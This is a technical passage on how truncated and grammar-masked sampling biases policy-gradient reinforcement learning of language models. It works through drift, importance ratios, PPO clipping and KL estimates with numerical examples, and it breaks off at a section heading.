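Top-p at 0.9 always keeps at least nine tenths of the probability under the model that sets the mask, but a grammar guarantees no minimum because it allows tokens regardless of their probability. In the fourth row of the table, suppose the model gives ` true` a probability of 0.02, ` false` 0.01, and tokens that begin a prose explanation the remaining 0.97. The kept mass is 0.03, and rescaling gives ` true` a probability of 0.667 and ` false` 0.333, so the answer now depends on the ratio between two probabilities that were both very small.

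*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the kept mass under a grammar the feasible mass, and shows that its effects accumulate over a text. At each position, the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the masked one is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = -\log \pi(S)$$

This is 3.5 nats when the kept mass is 0.03, compared with at most 0.11 nats for top-p at 0.9 on the model's own probabilities. In the paper's toy example, the feasible mass was below 0.53 at every token and close to zero at the first few tokens.

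The order matters when combining a grammar with top-p, as it does with NLPO's mask and top-k. If a few prose tokens share the 0.97 probability, top-p applied first removes both legal values, so the grammar has to come before it.

### What the model learns under a grammar mask

The policy-gradient formula shows how training under such a mask would change the model. This example treats the prose as one token with probability 0.97, gives each token its own logit, and assumes the sampler draws ` true`. The table shows the change in each logit, in units of the step size. The learner that applies the mask is a renormalized learner.

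| Learner | Advantage | ` true` | ` false` | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the mask | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Applies the mask | −1 | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Ignores the mask | +1 | +0.98 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Ignores the mask | −1 | −0.98 | +0.01 | +0.97 |

The first learner improves at choosing between the legal values but gets no training in preferring them to prose. Suppose repeated updates raise the logit of ` true` by 1 and lower the logit of ` false` by 1. The model now chooses ` true` 94 per cent of the time with the mask on, up from 67, but still writes prose 94 per cent of the time with the mask off. Where the grammar allows only one token, such as the closing brace, the gradient is zero, as it is wherever NLPO's mask keeps a single token. The learner therefore gets no direct training on the fixed parts of the format.

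The second learner does receive such training, but its direction depends on the reward. A good answer makes legal tokens more likely and prose less likely, while a bad answer does the opposite, even though it is also well formed.

Methods that compare responses within a group, such as RLOO, largely cancel this effect on the fixed parts because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If every response begins with `{"` and has equal weight, the updates that raise and lower that token's probability cancel exactly, so training teaches neither learner to open the bracket. Training without a mask can teach this, because some responses in the group open the bracket and others don't.

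These predictions are derived rather than measured, and they ignore shared weights, through which training at one position could make the format more or less likely at another. The closest measurement comes from games, where Huang and Ontañón's agents did worse once the mask for illegal moves was removed. A direct test would measure the share of outputs that are valid without the grammar, before and after training.

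### Legal tokens can lead to a poor text

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking also changes the relative probabilities of valid texts from those under the original model, though only when generation takes more than one token. This happens because the mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely the model is to complete one.

One example is a grammar for strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but the only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so there are 17 valid strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the case of a model that gives every string the same probability. If the model samples freely and invalid strings are discarded, 00000 makes up 1/17 of the remaining samples. Under the mask, it makes up half, because both digits are legal at the start. The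 model picks 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros.

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unrestricted model would go on to complete a valid text:

$$Q(y_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\; c(s_t, y_t)$$

Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. In the example, $c$ is 1 after an initial 1 and $1/16$ after an initial 0, because the model would then have to write four zeros without masking. The weights are therefore 1/2 and 1/32, which normalize to the correct probabilities, 16/17 and 1/17. Ordinary masking replaces every nonzero $c$ with 1, which multiplies the probability of a complete valid text by $1/\prod_t \pi(S_t)$, where $S_t$ is the kept set at position $t$. The texts that gain most are those where masking removed the most probability across positions.

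The distortion can be severe. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, for a binary string ending in 1. The model produced one about 90 per cent of the time without the grammar mask and 30 per cent with it, since many of the masked outputs were 00000.

Computing $c$ exactly would require summing over all possible continuations. Park and colleagues approximate it with the ASAp algorithm, which starts as ordinary masking and samples repeatedly from the same prompt. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed at each prefix and lowers its estimates of $c$ for those prefixes. The estimates converge to the true values, but slowly. On some of the 36 problems tested, 2,000 samples barely reduced the KL divergence from the target.

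A more faithful distribution does not guarantee better answers either. On one program-writing problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct samples out of 2,000 and masking gave 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it gave 69 correct samples and masking gave 363.

Other researchers have tried to correct the bias with less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp as too inefficient to be practical and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through a series of random changes. *AdapTrack* (2025) revises earlier tokens when they lead to a conflict with the constraint. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lightweight correction.

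ASAp is an especially poor fit for training because its estimates of $c$ apply to one prompt and one set of weights, and the weights change with every update.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the trap without estimating $c$, provided the reward is informative. Suppose the uniform model gets a reward of 1 for strings that end in 1. Under the mask, a string that starts with 0 always gets 0, while one that starts with 1 gets 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.25, so the initial 0 has an expected advantage of −0.25 and the initial 1 has +0.25. Training under the mask therefore makes the model less likely to start with 0. The bias is still a problem for exploration, because good text that the masked model rarely samples will rarely be rewarded.

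### Experiments with a grammar in the rollouts

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to avoid such traps on three tasks. The first task is translating English sentences into glosses, which are capitalized words that stand for the signs of a sign language. The other two are classifying scientific abstracts and extracting the names of people, places and organizations from news text, and both require JSON output.

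For one test sentence, the untrained model gave `THE` a probability of 0.82 as its first token. The grammar has no gloss `THE`, but it has longer ones that begin with those letters, so the mask allowed the token. The model then had to write `THEREFORE-DESC`, using tokens to which it gave almost no probability.

For each input, the model sampled three answers under the grammar mask, and beam search added a fourth. Training used no reference answers. A frozen copy of the original model scored each answer by how probable it was given the input and by how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. RLOO then updated the policy using the unmasked log-probabilities. Tuccio and colleagues chose the unmasked values because rescaling the probabilities after masking can make an answer look probable even if the model assigned a low probability to every token in it.

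All the scores below come from decoding under the grammar. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token the grammar allows, and beam search keeps three candidates.

| Model size | Training and decoding | Gloss, BLEU | Abstracts, F1 | Names, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Untrained, greedy | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.435 |
| 1B | Untrained, beam search | 0.390 | 0.385 | 0.590 |
| 1B | Trained, greedy | 0.570 | 0.394 | 0.578 |
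| 3B | Untrained, greedy | 0.628 | 0.442 | 0.681 |
| 3B | Untrained, beam search | 0.663 | 0.457 | 0.819 |
| 3B | Trained, greedy | 0.686 | 0.492 | 0.812 |
| 8B | Untrained, greedy | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.752 |
| 8B | Untrained, beam search | 0.632 | 0.512 | 0.857 |
| 8B | Trained, greedy | 0.754 | 0.560 | 0.787 |

Training improved greedy decoding in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. On glosses and abstracts, greedy decoding with the trained model also beat beam search with the untrained model, using about a third of the generation compute. On names, beam search with the untrained model remained better at every size. Its lead was 7 points with the largest model, though Tuccio and colleagues call the lead slight.

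They also compared the smallest trained model with methods that correct the mask's bias at inference without changing the weights. On glosses, drawing ten samples and reweighting them scored 0.302, below plain greedy decoding, while the trained model scored 0.554 on the same test sets. On abstracts, reweighting scored 0.442 and the trained model 0.400.

The results show that reinforcement learning works with a grammar in the rollouts, but not whether the grammar helped, because no run used the same rewards without the mask. No run computed the loss with masked probabilities either. Tuccio and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so their published standard deviations measure variation across test sets, not across training runs.

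If the code follows the printed loss, training should slightly lower the model's own probability of writing the fixed parts of the format, which matters for anyone who plans to remove the grammar later. The loss's KL term adds $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ for every candidate $y$, with $\beta = 0.02$, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 from each advantage. The effect of this subtraction would average to zero if the answers came from the unmasked policy, but they come from the masked policy and from beam search. On tokens that all four candidates share, the advantages cancel and only the subtraction remains.

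A grammar also permits some useless answers. When Tuccio and colleagues rewarded only the probability of the answer, the smallest model left empty 23.7 per cent of the name fields that should have had an entry, compared with 8.6 per cent before training. An empty field is always valid and is easy for a language model to predict.

Some recommendation systems represent each product or video as a short sequence of tokens. Most sequences correspond to no item, so the decoder has to stay within the catalog. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) both generate candidates by beam search, with a mask that allows only catalog items, and update the policy from the candidates' relative rewards. Zheng and colleagues write the importance ratio with the ordinary, unmasked softmax. They report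 that applying reinforcement learning directly often makes training unstable, which they attribute to the ratio-based objectives. The mask and the beam search are other possible causes, since the candidates are not samples from the distribution in the ratio's denominator.

### Rewarding valid format instead

Published training recipes for tool calls and text-to-SQL more often leave the vocabulary unrestricted and reward correct formatting. They differ in how much credit they give a well-formed wrong answer. *ToolRL* (2025) gives 1 point for the format and between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the call. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) gives 1 for a query that returns the right result, 0.1 for one that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. *Tool-R0* (2026) splits the format reward into 0.3 for including the required tag, 0.3 for content that parses and 0.4 for a recognizable call,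 so that the model gets some signal early in training. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only when both the format and the call are correct, with no partial credit, and reports that this worked best.

Partial credit matters because a reward can only reinforce what the model writes. If a model produces valid output 3 per cent of the time, a group of eight responses has a 78 per cent chance of containing no valid one. With a valid-or-invalid reward, every response in that group gets the same score, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal. Under a grammar mask, all eight responses are valid and the reward can distinguish good content from bad. Tuccio and colleagues give this as their reason for sampling under the grammar. Supervised training on a few well-formed examples is another way to address the shortage of valid responses.

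The measured effects of format rewards are mostly moderate:

- *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to call tools. Rewarding format alone gave an F1 score of 73.4 per cent, and rewarding the choice of tool alone gave 68.6.
- In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, removing the format reward lowered the average score from 53.42 to 52.18.
- Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to write business-process diagrams as JSON. A penalty for invalid output was essential for Qwen 2.5 14B and made no measurable difference to Llama 3.1 8B.

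A reward makes invalid output rarer but can't rule it out, as *ZeroGR* (2026) notes for recommendation. In *RL-Struct* (2025), a model trained with GRPO reached 89.7 per cent structural accuracy, while constrained decoding with the Outlines software was nearly perfect but up to six times slower. The slowdown depends on the software. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* reports that DOMINO adds little or no delay, and in many cases generates faster than unconstrained decoding.

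*RL-Struct* compares its reward-trained model with constrained decoding, and Rombach and colleagues vary both the penalty for invalid output and the use of a grammar. Both apply the grammar only at inference, not in the training rollouts. None of these experiments compares masking the rollouts with using a format reward, so the choice depends mainly on whether the finished model will always run with a grammar. If it will, the model doesn't need to produce the format unaided, and training under the grammar matches the conditions of use. If some users will run the model without one, unmasked rollouts with a format reward are safer, because they train the model to produce the format on its own.

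The benefit of a mask also shrinks as the model improves. Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, applied a grammar at inference to models writing SQL for the Spider benchmark. The grammar raised the share of queries with correct results by 13 percentage points for a model with half a billion parameters, but by about 1 point for one with seven billion. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that a well-matched constraint helped a small model more than a large one. A model that nearly always writes valid output already gives legal tokens almost all the probability, so the mask changes little in sampling or training.

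Whoever writes the schema also has to decide which part of the output it applies to. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraining the final answer generally helps, while constraining the reasoning before it helps only under suitable conditions. An engineer can therefore leave the reasoning unconstrained and apply the grammar when the answer begins.

The schema must also include every answer that could be right. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes a system that has to choose among ten tools or call none. Its schema needs a "none" option as well as the ten tool names. Without that option, the model would have to call a tool during training even when none of the tools could answer the user's question, and no rollout could earn a reward for declining.

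## Why truncated sampling biases the policy gradient and its importance ratios

Top-p, NLPO's mask and a grammar choose the kept set $S$ differently, but all three sample from a distribution $\mu$ that is the policy $\pi$ restricted to $S$ and divided by the kept mass $\pi(S)$. Some training programs draw tokens from $\mu$ but differentiate $\log \pi$ over the whole vocabulary. Huang and Ontañón's naive masking does this, and the error it caused in their four-action example occurs whenever $S$ leaves out some of the policy's probability. Importance ratios, the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution, don't remove this error.

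### A constant reward should change nothing

Suppose every response earns the same advantage $c$. The reward then gives no reason to prefer one token to another, so the expected update should be zero. Drawing token $a$ changes the logits by $\eta c(e_a - \pi)$. Averaged over draws from $\pi$, this is $\eta c(\pi - \pi) = 0$. Averaged over draws from $\mu$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[\Delta z] = \eta c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

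In the four-token example, the policy's probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and top-p at 0.9 excludes the fourth token. The logits therefore change by +0.026, +0.016, +0.008 and −0.050, in units of $\eta c$. If $c$ is positive, the update raises the combined probability of the three kept tokens and lowers that of the fourth, although there was no difference in reward between them.

With the full vocabulary, the model draws the fourth token about once in twenty draws. That draw raises the token's logit by $0.95\eta c$, and each of the other nineteen lowers it by $0.05\eta c$, so the changes cancel. With truncation, the model never draws the fourth token, so every draw lowers its logit.

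Wang and colleagues show that this shift is $\eta c$ times the gradient of $\log \pi(S)$, with the kept set held fixed. A constant positive advantage therefore raises the model's kept mass and brings $\pi$ closer to $\mu$, while a constant negative advantage does the opposite.

The absolute logit changes sum to $2\eta |c|$ times the excluded mass, or $0.10\eta |c|$ in the example. When top-p uses the policy's own probabilities, this sum is at most $2\eta |c|(1-p)$ at any position. Top-k and grammars have no comparable limit, because they can exclude nearly all the probability.

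### Drift and signal

Real rewards differ between responses, so the update also contains useful information. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts. Let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t)$ be the gradient for the sampled token, and let $R$ be the reward or advantage of the response. At a given prefix, meaning the prompt and the text so far, the expected update is

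$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu}(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

This is the ordinary identity for the average of a product. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average at that prefix, so it would be the same whichever token had led to the reward. The signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. When $\mu = \pi$, the average of $s$ is zero, so only the signal remains.

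Suppose the second of the four tokens earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the advantage. The table shows the expected change in each logit, in units of $\eta$.

| Sampling | Baseline | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | Any | −0.150 | +0.210 | −0.045 | −0.015 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | −0.158 | +0.221 | −0.047 | −0.016 |
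| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.316 | −0.166 | +0.216 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.171 | +0.213 | −0.051 | +0.009 |

With the full vocabulary, the baseline does not change the expected update. Under top-p, it determines whether the fourth token's logit falls, stays the same or rises, even though the sampler never drew that token. A baseline of 0.316, the sampler's average reward, makes the average advantage zero and removes the drift.

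At a single position, the uncorrected update is proportional to the correct gradient for a different task, in which every excluded token has an advantage of zero. With a baseline of 0, this amounts to assuming that the fourth token has a reward of 0. That happens to be true here, so the table's second row is the first row divided by 0.95. With a baseline of 0.5, it amounts to assuming that the fourth token has a reward of 0.5, which is higher than the sampled tokens' average of 0.316, so the update makes the fourth token more likely.

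The drift in this example is much smaller than the signal, but the example has a token that decides the reward. Most tokens in a long response have little effect on whether the answer is right, so their signal is close to zero on average. Drift still affects every position where the mask excludes some probability and the average advantage isn't zero.

At some positions, the expected update is entirely drift. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.97 and top-p is 0.95, the sampler always picks that token. The reward then can't depend on which token is picked, so the signal is zero. A full-vocabulary learner still raises that token's logit by $0.03\eta A$ on each visit. Wang and colleagues found that top-p kept only one token at about 60 per cent of positions in a nine-billion-parameter model's rollouts. Each of these positions contributes little drift, because the excluded mass is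 small.

Drift can also compound. Marek and Ryabinin argue that training a model to imitate a fixed teacher is usually harmless because the model eventually matches the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the sampler is a distorted copy of the learner and receives the learner's new weights after each update, so the learner's target keeps moving. Under truncation, the sampler applies the same rule to the updated probabilities, which may already be more concentrated.

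### Why group-centered rewards don't remove the drift

The drift at a prefix depends on the average advantage of the responses that pass through it. This average usually isn't zero, even though the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Marek and Ryabinin point out that a prefix likely to lead to a correct answer has a positive expected advantage, and a prefix containing a mistake has a negative one.

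Wang and colleagues give an example with two-token responses. The first token chooses one of two branches with equal probability and alone determines the reward, which is 1 on the first branch and 0 on the second. The second token has two possible values, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on the first branch, and 0.99 and 0.01 on the second. On each branch, the truncated sampler keeps only the more likely value of the second token.

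In a large group, the average reward is about 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel across the group. On the first branch, the expected update raises the likelier value's logit by $0.5 \times 0.2\,\eta = 0.10\eta$ and lowers the other's by the same amount. On the second branch, it lowers the likelier value's logit by $0.005\eta$ and raises the other's. These changes can't cancel because the two branches have separate probabilities and different excluded masses, so the model's distribution becomes sharper for a token that has nothing to do with success.

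After a mistake, drift has the opposite effect. The expected advantage is negative, so training lowers the probabilities of the sampled tokens and raises those of the excluded ones. Some excluded tokens might begin a useful correction, but most may be nonsense, and no rollout has included any of them at that position.

Responses of different lengths add another imbalance. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,500. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 and sum to zero over the four responses. If the loss gives every token equal weight, however, the average advantage per token is

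$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.5 - 3{,}000 \times 0.5}{4{,}000} = -0.25$$

Three quarters of the tokens belong to wrong answers, so the drift mostly moves the learner away from the sampler.

A baseline that predicts the average reward at each prefix would solve both problems. PPO trains a value network to make that prediction, and Marek and Ryabinin note that an exact value network would cancel the drift in expectation. In practice the network is only approximate, so some drift remains wherever its prediction is wrong.

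### The importance ratio is the kept mass

An importance ratio corrects for a sampler that draws some tokens too often and others too rarely, by giving less weight to the first kind and more to the second. A truncated sampler overrepresents every kept token by the same factor. For any token in $S$,

$$\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)} = \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi(v)/\pi(S)} = \pi(S)$$

In the four-token example, the ratio is 0.95 whichever token the sampler draws, so multiplying the update by it makes every logit change 5 per cent smaller. The drift from a constant advantage becomes +0.025, +0.015, +0.0075 and −0.0475, but its direction does not change.

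The general formula shows what is missing. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the sampled token, *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) derives

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(v)}{\mu(v)}\,f(v)\right] = \sum_{v \in S} \pi(v)\,f(v)$$

The ratio gives each kept token its correct contribution, but the unrestricted policy's average also includes the excluded tokens, whose contributions the ratio can't supply. With a constant advantage, the fourth token's missing contribution to the four logits is −0.025, −0.015, −0.0075 and +0.0475. Adding it to the corrected drift gives exactly zero at each logit.

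Wang and colleagues prove that no other set of weights on the sampled tokens would work either. With a constant positive advantage, each sampled token lowers an excluded token's logit by the excluded token's probability times the sampled token's weight. The average change can be zero only if the weights, averaged over the sampler, sum to zero. In that case, the terms that lower the kept tokens' logits also cancel, so each kept token's logit changes by its own weight times its sampling probability. These changes are all zero only if every weight is zero, in which case the policy learns nothing.

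Marek and Ryabinin write that importance sampling cancels drift exactly. This requires the sampler to be able to draw every token that the learner can, a condition called absolute continuity. The samplers they study meet this condition because they give every token some probability, even though their weights are noisy, less precise or outdated. A token mask breaks it because the sampler can no longer draw some tokens that the learner can.

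The error at one position depends on the excluded mass, $1 - \pi(S)$. If $|f|$ is at most $M$, the missing contribution is at most $M(1 - \pi(S))$ in size, so a kept mass of 0.999 leaves little error at each position. This bound assumes that the ratio is otherwise correct, and it doesn't cover errors from clipping or errors that accumulate over a whole response.

### Temperature is different

Sampling at a temperature that the learner doesn't apply also makes $\mu$ differ from $\pi$, but the sampler can still draw every token. At $T = 0.5$, the sampler's probabilities in the example are about 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, and the importance ratios are 0.73, 1.22, 2.43 and 7.3. The sampler draws the fourth token about once in 146 attempts, but the ratio gives that draw 7.3 times the usual weight, which restores the token's proper share of the update.

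The next table compares the logit changes that a constant advantage produces, in units of $\eta c$. Ideally all of them would be zero.

| Sampler | Weight on each token | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | None | +0.0263 | +0.0158 | +0.0079 | −0.0500 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Exact ratio | +0.0250 | +0.0150 | +0.0075 | −0.0475 |
| Temperature 0.5 | None | +0.1849 | −0.0534 | −0.0884 | −0.0432 |
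| Temperature 0.5 | Exact ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Ratio capped at 2 | +0.0315 | +0.0189 | −0.0173 | −0.0332 |

Without a correction, this temperature distorts the update more than top-p does. The exact ratio removes all of the drift caused by temperature but almost none of the drift caused by truncation. Large ratios make the gradient very noisy, so engineers cap them, which reduces the noise but brings back part of the drift (last row). Under truncation, the ratio never exceeds 1, so a cap of 2 changes neither the bias nor the noise.

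A sampler that applies temperature and then top-p changes the relative weights of the tokens it keeps and excludes the rest. Exact importance ratios correct the weights but can't restore the excluded tokens.

### Which log-probabilities the engine reports

The inference engine stores a log-probability for each sampled token, and the learner computes its own. Each can be normalized over the full vocabulary or over the kept set, so there are four combinations. The table shows them for the second token, whose probability is 0.30 before truncation and 0.316 after. The engine and the learner have identical weights in this example.

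| Engine's probability | Learner's probability | Ratio | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before truncation, 0.30 | Full vocabulary, 0.30 | 1 | Unchanged |
| After truncation, 0.316 | Full vocabulary, 0.30 | 0.95 | Reduced by 5% |
| After truncation, 0.316 | Kept set only, 0.316 | 1 | None |
| Before truncation, 0.30 | Kept set only, 0.316 | 1.05 | None |

The case in the first row is the easiest to miss. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM returns log-probabilities from before truncation by default, which don't match the probabilities with which the engine drew the tokens. The ratio is then 1, so the sampler and the learner appear to agree perfectly on a chart of ratios, and the ratio can't be used to detect or correct the truncation.

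In the second row, the ratio is correct for the kept tokens, and because it differs from 1, we can at least tell that the engine truncated its samples. The third row describes a renormalized learner, for which a constant advantage has no effect. This learner requires the correct kept set at every position, as the next section explains.

The fourth row also has no drift, because the learner is again renormalized, but its ratio overweights positions with a low kept mass. At a kept mass of 0.5, the update would be twice the correct size.

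Large training systems often keep PPO's ratio separate from the ratio that corrects for differences between the learner and the inference engine. Lambert explains that if an engineer uses the engine's log-probabilities as the old policy's, a single ratio combines the two. That ratio can differ from 1 before the first gradient step, and under truncation it starts at the kept mass.

### PPO clipping when the kept mass is low

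That starting value interferes with PPO's clipping. Suppose the kept mass is 0.5, the engine reports probabilities after truncation, and the learner uses the full vocabulary. Every sampled token then starts with a ratio of 0.5, below the lower clipping bound of 0.8 set by the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$. PPO therefore treats each token as if the learner had already halved its probability during this batch.

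If the token's advantage is negative, the gradient is zero because the ratio is already below 0.8, so the model learns nothing from bad responses at that position. If the advantage is positive, the model still learns from good responses, but the gradient is half its usual size.

| Kept mass | Gradient for a positive advantage | Gradient for a negative advantage | Rise in probability before clipping |
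|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 times |
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 1.26 times |
| 0.80 | 80% | At the edge of clipping | 1.5 times |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 2.4 times |

The last column shows that the clip also becomes a much weaker limit on how fast the policy changes. With a kept mass of 0.5, a sampled token's probability could rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in a single batch without any clipping.

Clipping can create drift even when the advantages balance. Suppose half the responses at a prefix have an advantage of +1 and half have −1, regardless of which token follows. The average is zero, so there would be no drift without the ratio. At a kept mass of 0.5, each positive response is weighted by 0.5 and each negative response by zero, so the average weighted advantage is +0.25. The update therefore moves the learner toward the sampler. This raises the kept mass, and once the ratio exceeds 0.8,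 the negative responses count again.

Whether training reaches such values depends on the mask. Top-p at 0.9 on the policy's own probabilities rules them out at the start of a batch, but ROLL's default top-p of 0.7, a lagging NLPO mask and a grammar mask all allow them. TrufLL's importance-weighted variant had the same problem on VQAv2.

Clipping has a related effect even if the engine samples from the full vocabulary. Wang and colleagues show that when a program takes several gradient steps on one batch, clipping acts like truncation to the set $U$ of tokens that PPO hasn't clipped. A constant advantage $c$ then has the expected gradient

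$$c\,\pi(U)\,(\pi_U - \pi)$$

where $\pi_U$ is the policy restricted to $U$ and rescaled. Suppose earlier steps have raised the first token's probability from 0.40 to 0.50, so that its ratio of 1.25 is beyond the upper limit, and the other three tokens now have their usual probabilities. With a positive $c$, PPO ignores the first token's own draws but still lowers its logit on every other draw. The four logits change by −0.25, +0.15, +0.075 and +0.025. Here the excluded token is the most likely one, so the drift moves probability in the opposite direction from top-p's.

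### Ratios for whole responses

Token-level ratios have a limitation that has nothing to do with masks: they correct the choice of the next token but not how often the sampler reaches each prefix. The exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. Under truncation, this product is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(S_t)$$

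If the kept tokens hold 0.99 of the probability at each position, the importance ratio for a 1,000-token response is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the response would have almost no effect on the model.

The number is so small because the two distributions really do differ. Averaged over the sampler's responses, the product equals the probability that the unrestricted model would stay inside the kept sets for a whole response. If the kept sets hold 0.99 of the probability at each token, only about 1 in 23,000 of the model's thousand-token responses would do so. The rest contain at least one token that the mask forbids, so the sampler never produces them, and reweighting the responses it does produce cannot replace them. For this reason, *When All Rollouts Fail* notes that a full correction would require the sampler to cover complete responses as well as single tokens.

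The product also gives short responses much more weight than long ones. A response of 500 tokens has a ratio of about 0.0066, about 150 times that of a response twice as long. Two correct solutions with equal rewards would affect the gradient very differently just because one contains more steps.

Multiplying the ratios can even bias the update for a token sampled without truncation. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the first token has two options, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and is drawn from the full distribution. The second token is truncated to its most likely value, which has a probability of 0.51 after the first option and 0.99 after the second. Every response earns the same reward. With token-level ratios, the first token's expected update is correctly zero. With the product, responses that begin with the first option have a weight of 0.51, and the others have a weight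 of 0.99. The first option's logit therefore falls by $0.077\eta$ and the second's rises by the same amount, so training shifts probability toward the option after which truncation removes less.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) avoids the very small numbers by using one ratio per response, which Lambert describes as the geometric mean of the token ratios. Here that mean is 0.99 at any length, which removes the penalty on length, but the ratio is no longer an exact correction. Every token in a response gets the same weight, which is still lower for responses with a lower average kept mass, and the excluded tokens are still missing from the samples.

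Rules that discard responses with extreme ratios also need care. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that cap or mask the product of the ratios. A cap limits only large values, so it would leave a product of 0.00004 unchanged. At a kept mass of 0.99, a mask with a lower bound of, say, 0.5 would reject every response longer than 68 tokens, while the same bound applied to each token's ratio would reject nothing.

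### KL estimates from truncated samples

Truncation also distorts a KL penalty estimated only from the sampled tokens. In the NLPO example with a lagging mask, the estimate was negative because the sample omitted a token that had gained probability.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, the troubleshooting guide for its TRL training library, warns that ordinary top-k sampling can have the same effect. Since a negative estimate adds to the reward, a model may learn to exploit this error much more easily than it learns the task. The guide recommends turning top-k off, setting top-p to 1 and removing any minimum length.

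Enforcing a minimum response length masks one token, the end-of-text marker, until the response is long enough. Suppose the starting model gives the marker a probability of 0.01, and training raises this to 0.99 while leaving the other tokens in the same proportions. Because the mask removes the marker, the distribution of sampled text doesn't change. But each sampled token is now 99 times less probable under the learner than under the starting model. The KL estimate from the sampled tokens is therefore −4.6 nats per token, while the true divergence is +4.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, twenty such tokens would add 9.2 to the reward.

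Hugging Face describes this case in reverse, with the learner giving the end marker a very low probability and the other tokens high ones. That would make the estimate positive. The estimate is negative only if the learner moves probability to the token that the mask forbids.

The effect of a negative estimate on training depends on where the penalty enters the formula. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward without differentiating it, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus. A bonus shared by all sampled tokens acts like a positive advantage, which raises the kept mass and tends to shrink the bonus. But the model could still increase its reward by generating text that leads to positions where the kept mass is low.

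GRPO usually puts the penalty for moving away from the starting model in the loss and differentiates it. If the penalty is the plain difference of log-probabilities, its average gradient is zero under full sampling. Under truncation, the average gradient is $\beta \nabla \log \pi(S)$, so minimizing the loss lowers $\pi(S)$, the total probability of the kept tokens. The penalty therefore pushes probability onto tokens that never appear in a rollout.

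The opposite error can occur if the learner's log-probabilities are normalized over the kept set and the starting model's over the full vocabulary. Even if the two models are identical, each token then adds $-\log \pi(S)$ to the KL estimate. At a kept mass of 0.99, a response of 1,000 tokens appears to have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Hugging Face advises keeping this measure between 0 and 10, so the mask alone would put it at the top of that range before any training.

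### Numerical mismatch and stale rollouts

Importance ratios work better for two other differences between sampler and learner that often occur alongside truncation, because in both cases the sampler still gives every token some probability. The first is numerical differences between the inference engine and the training framework. Yu and colleagues found that most of these ratios lie close to 1 but a few are very large, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The two programs sometimes choose different sub-networks for the same token. The remaining problem is noise from the large ratios. The second difference is stale rollouts, which come from older weights, often because long responses take hours to finish. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, clipped importance ratios removed the effect of rollouts up to 32 steps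 old but left most of the effect of truncation.

The mismatch from truncation can also differ in size from the mismatch that exists without it. With truncation off, the average KL divergence between engine and learner in *Stale but Stable* was on the order of 0.001 per token. Keeping 0.99 of the probability mass adds 0.01 by itself if the engine returns probabilities computed after truncation, but adds nothing visible if it returns those computed before.

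## Matching the learner to the truncated sampler

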